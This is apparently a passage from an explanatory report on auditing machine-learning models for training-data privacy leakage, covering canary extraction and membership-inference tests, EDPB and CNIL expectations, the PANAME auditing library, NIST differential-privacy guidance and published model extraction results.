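The extraction test used the 991 canaries that the model had trained on 20 times each. For each canary, the auditor gave the model the text leading up to the policy number. The model's most probable continuation never completed the number, but the true success rate of this test could still be about 0.3%.

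The auditor did not test LiRA, attacks that use only the chatbot's replies, or repeated sampling of continuations. The results also do not cover later versions of the model.

The company cannot say that the data is protected. An attacker with a single email does only slightly better than chance, but an attacker who has all of a customer's emails and sees the token probabilities can tell that some customers were in the data, and flags unusual customers about three times as often as average ones. The company has a good reason to keep the token probabilities private, and it should test attacks on the chatbot's replies before launch.

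The full report is also better news for the company than the short one. The attack found 40% of the single canaries in the control and 3% in the real model, so the noise stopped most of what this attack could detect. The 50.4% figure could not have shown this, because the loss attack might have scored the same on a model with no protection.

### What official bodies ask for

Under the EDPB's 2024 Opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person in the training data. An average over 10,000 customers cannot establish this. In the invented audit, the row for unusual customers is more relevant to the legal question than the overall accuracy, although it too is an average, over 500 people.

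The Opinion tells regulators to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests. It also says that passing tests against widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The presence or absence of any single kind of evidence does not settle whether a model is anonymous.

Much of the documentation that the EDPB wants regulators to look for is also in the list above. Ideally, the developer's files include:

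- the threat model and risk assessments behind the privacy measures
- who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, with the results
- measures of how likely re-identification is, based on the current state of the art
- the ratio of training data to parameters, and an analysis of how it affects the model
- what the developer told the organisations that deploy the model about remaining risks.

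The Opinion leaves the choice of measures open and does not require canaries, a positive control or a TPR at a low FPR, so a developer could enter only "accuracy 50.4%" under results. But if a regulator cannot confirm from the files that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability under EU data protection law, even if the model leaks very little.

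The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for consultation until 30 October 2026, make the threat model even more important. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply this to models, the insurer may need separate conclusions for customers who use the chatbot and for a contractor who holds the weights.

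CNIL, the French data protection authority, reads the 2024 Opinion as nearly requiring attack tests. According to its *PANAME* (2025), developers must very often show that a model trained on personal data resists privacy attacks if they want it to fall outside EU data protection law. Because the EDPB also limits what tests can prove, attack results are usually necessary for a claim of anonymity but not sufficient. CNIL finalised its recommendations on developing AI systems in July 2025, and its *Artificial intelligence* lists the application of the law to models among the points they clarify.

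The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on proven guarantees, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It arranges the factors a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common pitfalls, or "privacy hazards", that arise when developers put the mathematics into practice. As an example of a claim that needs examining, NIST cites a software vendor's guarantee that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. NIST also warns that a lack of standards can make differential privacy harder to use well.

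The guidance in SP 800-226 is therefore most useful for assessing the proven ε, rather than the empirical ε. An organisation that buys a model with "ε = 8" can ask what counts as one record and whether the software matches the proof. An attack result doesn't settle either question, though it can sometimes show that an answer is wrong.

### PANAME

PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is an open-source library that CNIL developed with the research institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the government digital regulation unit PEReN. They started the project in June 2025 because existing attacks were scattered across the academic literature, research code often needed a lot of work before companies could use it, and there was no standard way to run the tests. Aubard (2026) reports in *PANAME* that CNIL put the first version online in December 2026, after about thirty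 volunteer companies had tried it.

An audit with the library has five steps:

1. The auditor connects the library to the model, either on a local machine or through an online interface.
2. The auditor sets up the datasets.
3. The library runs the attack.
4. The library calculates measures of risk.
5. The library generates a report.

According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, PANAME's attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction, with black-box or white-box access. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for volunteers to test the library, explains the last two. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as someone's age, sex and postcode, and tries different values for the missing part, such as income. The value that makes the model most confident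 is probably the true one. In data reconstruction, the attacker starts with random noise and gradually changes it to make the model more confident that it shows a particular person. A recognisable face may eventually appear.

Attribute inference needs its own baseline. Anyone who knows that a postcode is wealthy can guess that a resident has a high income, whether or not the resident was in the training data. An auditor should therefore report how often the attack guesses correctly for people in the training data and for similar people outside it.

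CNIL's call also shows how much an audit depends on the developer. On the application form, CNIL asked volunteers for the model's size and training method, the kind of access they could provide, their computing resources and the staff time they could spare. It also asked whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, why not. Two companies could run the same library and get equally clean results, one from an attack with many shadow models and the other from an attack that used only the model's confidence. Each company should report which attack it used.

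A standard library makes audits easier to compare, but the developer still has to make some decisions before training. If the developer didn't hold out any customers or plant any canaries, the auditor will have to look for comparable non-members afterwards, with the problems that causes.

Aubard quotes CNIL's warning that a negative audit result does not definitively rule out every risk of a leak. CNIL and its partners also plan a workshop in early 2027 and a scientific challenge.

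### What other tools and model reports disclose

Some tools print far less than a reader needs. The two-line sample output of *Privacy Auditing Toolkit for PyTorch*, a small open-source project, gives an AUC of 0.641 for membership inference, with the warning "leakage detected", and an AUC of 0.571 for model inversion, a form of reconstruction, with no warning. It omits the number of records, so a reader can't judge the second figure. If the test used 100 members and 100 non-members, an attack that guessed at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With 1,000 of each, 0.571 would be more than five standard deviations above chance.

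In the same example, the user splits the training set into members and non-members. This works only if the developer trained the model on the members alone. If the developer trained it on the whole set, both groups are members, and membership inference will have an AUC near 0.5 however much the model leaks.

Meta's auditing library and Synth-MIA can both report the highest of many results. Anyone who includes such a figure in a report should also state how many results the tool chose from and whether the auditor checked the highest one on new data.

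Developers of large language models sometimes publish extraction results. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, the model family that Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned, describes a test on a large sample of the training data. Google gave the models 50 tokens from a text and checked whether they produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. The models memorised less than earlier ones, and an automated detector found no personal information in the memorised output.

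This covers the extraction item fairly well, because a reader knows the prompt length and what counted as a match. But a rate over sampled passages does not measure the risk to the most exposed passages, and a longer prompt can reveal much more, as it did for *Beloved*. The detector can also miss personal information that has no standard format, such as an account of someone's illness.

Google's 2025 report on VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, meets more of the list's requirements. It states a proven ε of at most 2, a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit these bounds protect, which is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google also ran an extraction test with 50-token prompts and detected no memorisation. Because the report states the unit, readers can see that someone whose details occur in hundreds of sequences may have very little protection.

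### Is full reporting too expensive or too helpful to attackers?

Strong audits can be very expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End* (2025) reports that early audits of differential privacy ran the software millions of times, while cheaper single-run audits often miss bugs in complex training procedures. A small company might reasonably say that it can't afford an informative audit.

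But most items on the list take almost no extra work, because they record what the auditor did anyway. Describing the threat model, the failed attacks, the counts and the untested cases takes a few pages. A word-counting baseline runs in minutes on an ordinary computer. In the invented audit, the full report required one extra fine-tuning run, for the positive control. For a model that costs millions to train, a developer could run the control on a smaller model and say so. The developer can also leave out an item that is too expensive, as long as it draws a weaker conclusion to match.

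*PANORAMIA*, by Kazmi and colleagues, describes a way to audit an existing model without retraining it or holding out data. The method needs only part of the training data and uses artificial records as non-members. Artificial records may differ from real ones, so the method also measures how well a classifier can separate the two groups without the model, and subtracts this from the result of the attack. Both values are lower bounds, so the difference can overstate the leak. If the first bound is 2.0 and the second is 1.2, the difference is 0.8, but the classifier's true value might be 1.7, and then the attack has shown a leak of only 0.3. A report should therefore present the result as an estimate of leakage, not as a proven minimum.

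The security objection is stronger for some items than for others. An attacker could use a list of the most exposed customers to choose targets, and publishing the scores of real records could reveal who was in the training data. A prompt that makes a live chatbot recite someone's address should stay private at least until the developer has fixed the problem. If the model's weights are already public, nobody can fix the copies, and the developer may have to keep the prompt private permanently.

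An audit report can still disclose its methods and overall rates. The attacks are already public, and PANAME and Meta's library make them easy to run. Because the people in the canaries do not exist, the auditor can also publish every canary's score and coin toss so that outsiders can check the calculations. The developer can give the sensitive details to the regulator and publish the rest. This fits the EDPB's Opinion, under which regulators are expected to examine the developer's files and look for documentation of remaining risks written for deployers or the people in the data.

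An audit can also endanger privacy, since a successful extraction test produces personal data. CNIL told its volunteers that testing such models may count as processing personal data under EU law. The volunteers had to work in a secure environment, limit access to authorised staff, keep a record of what they did, and make no decisions about individuals based on the results. An audit report can state how the auditor stored the extracted text and who had access to it, without reproducing any of the text.
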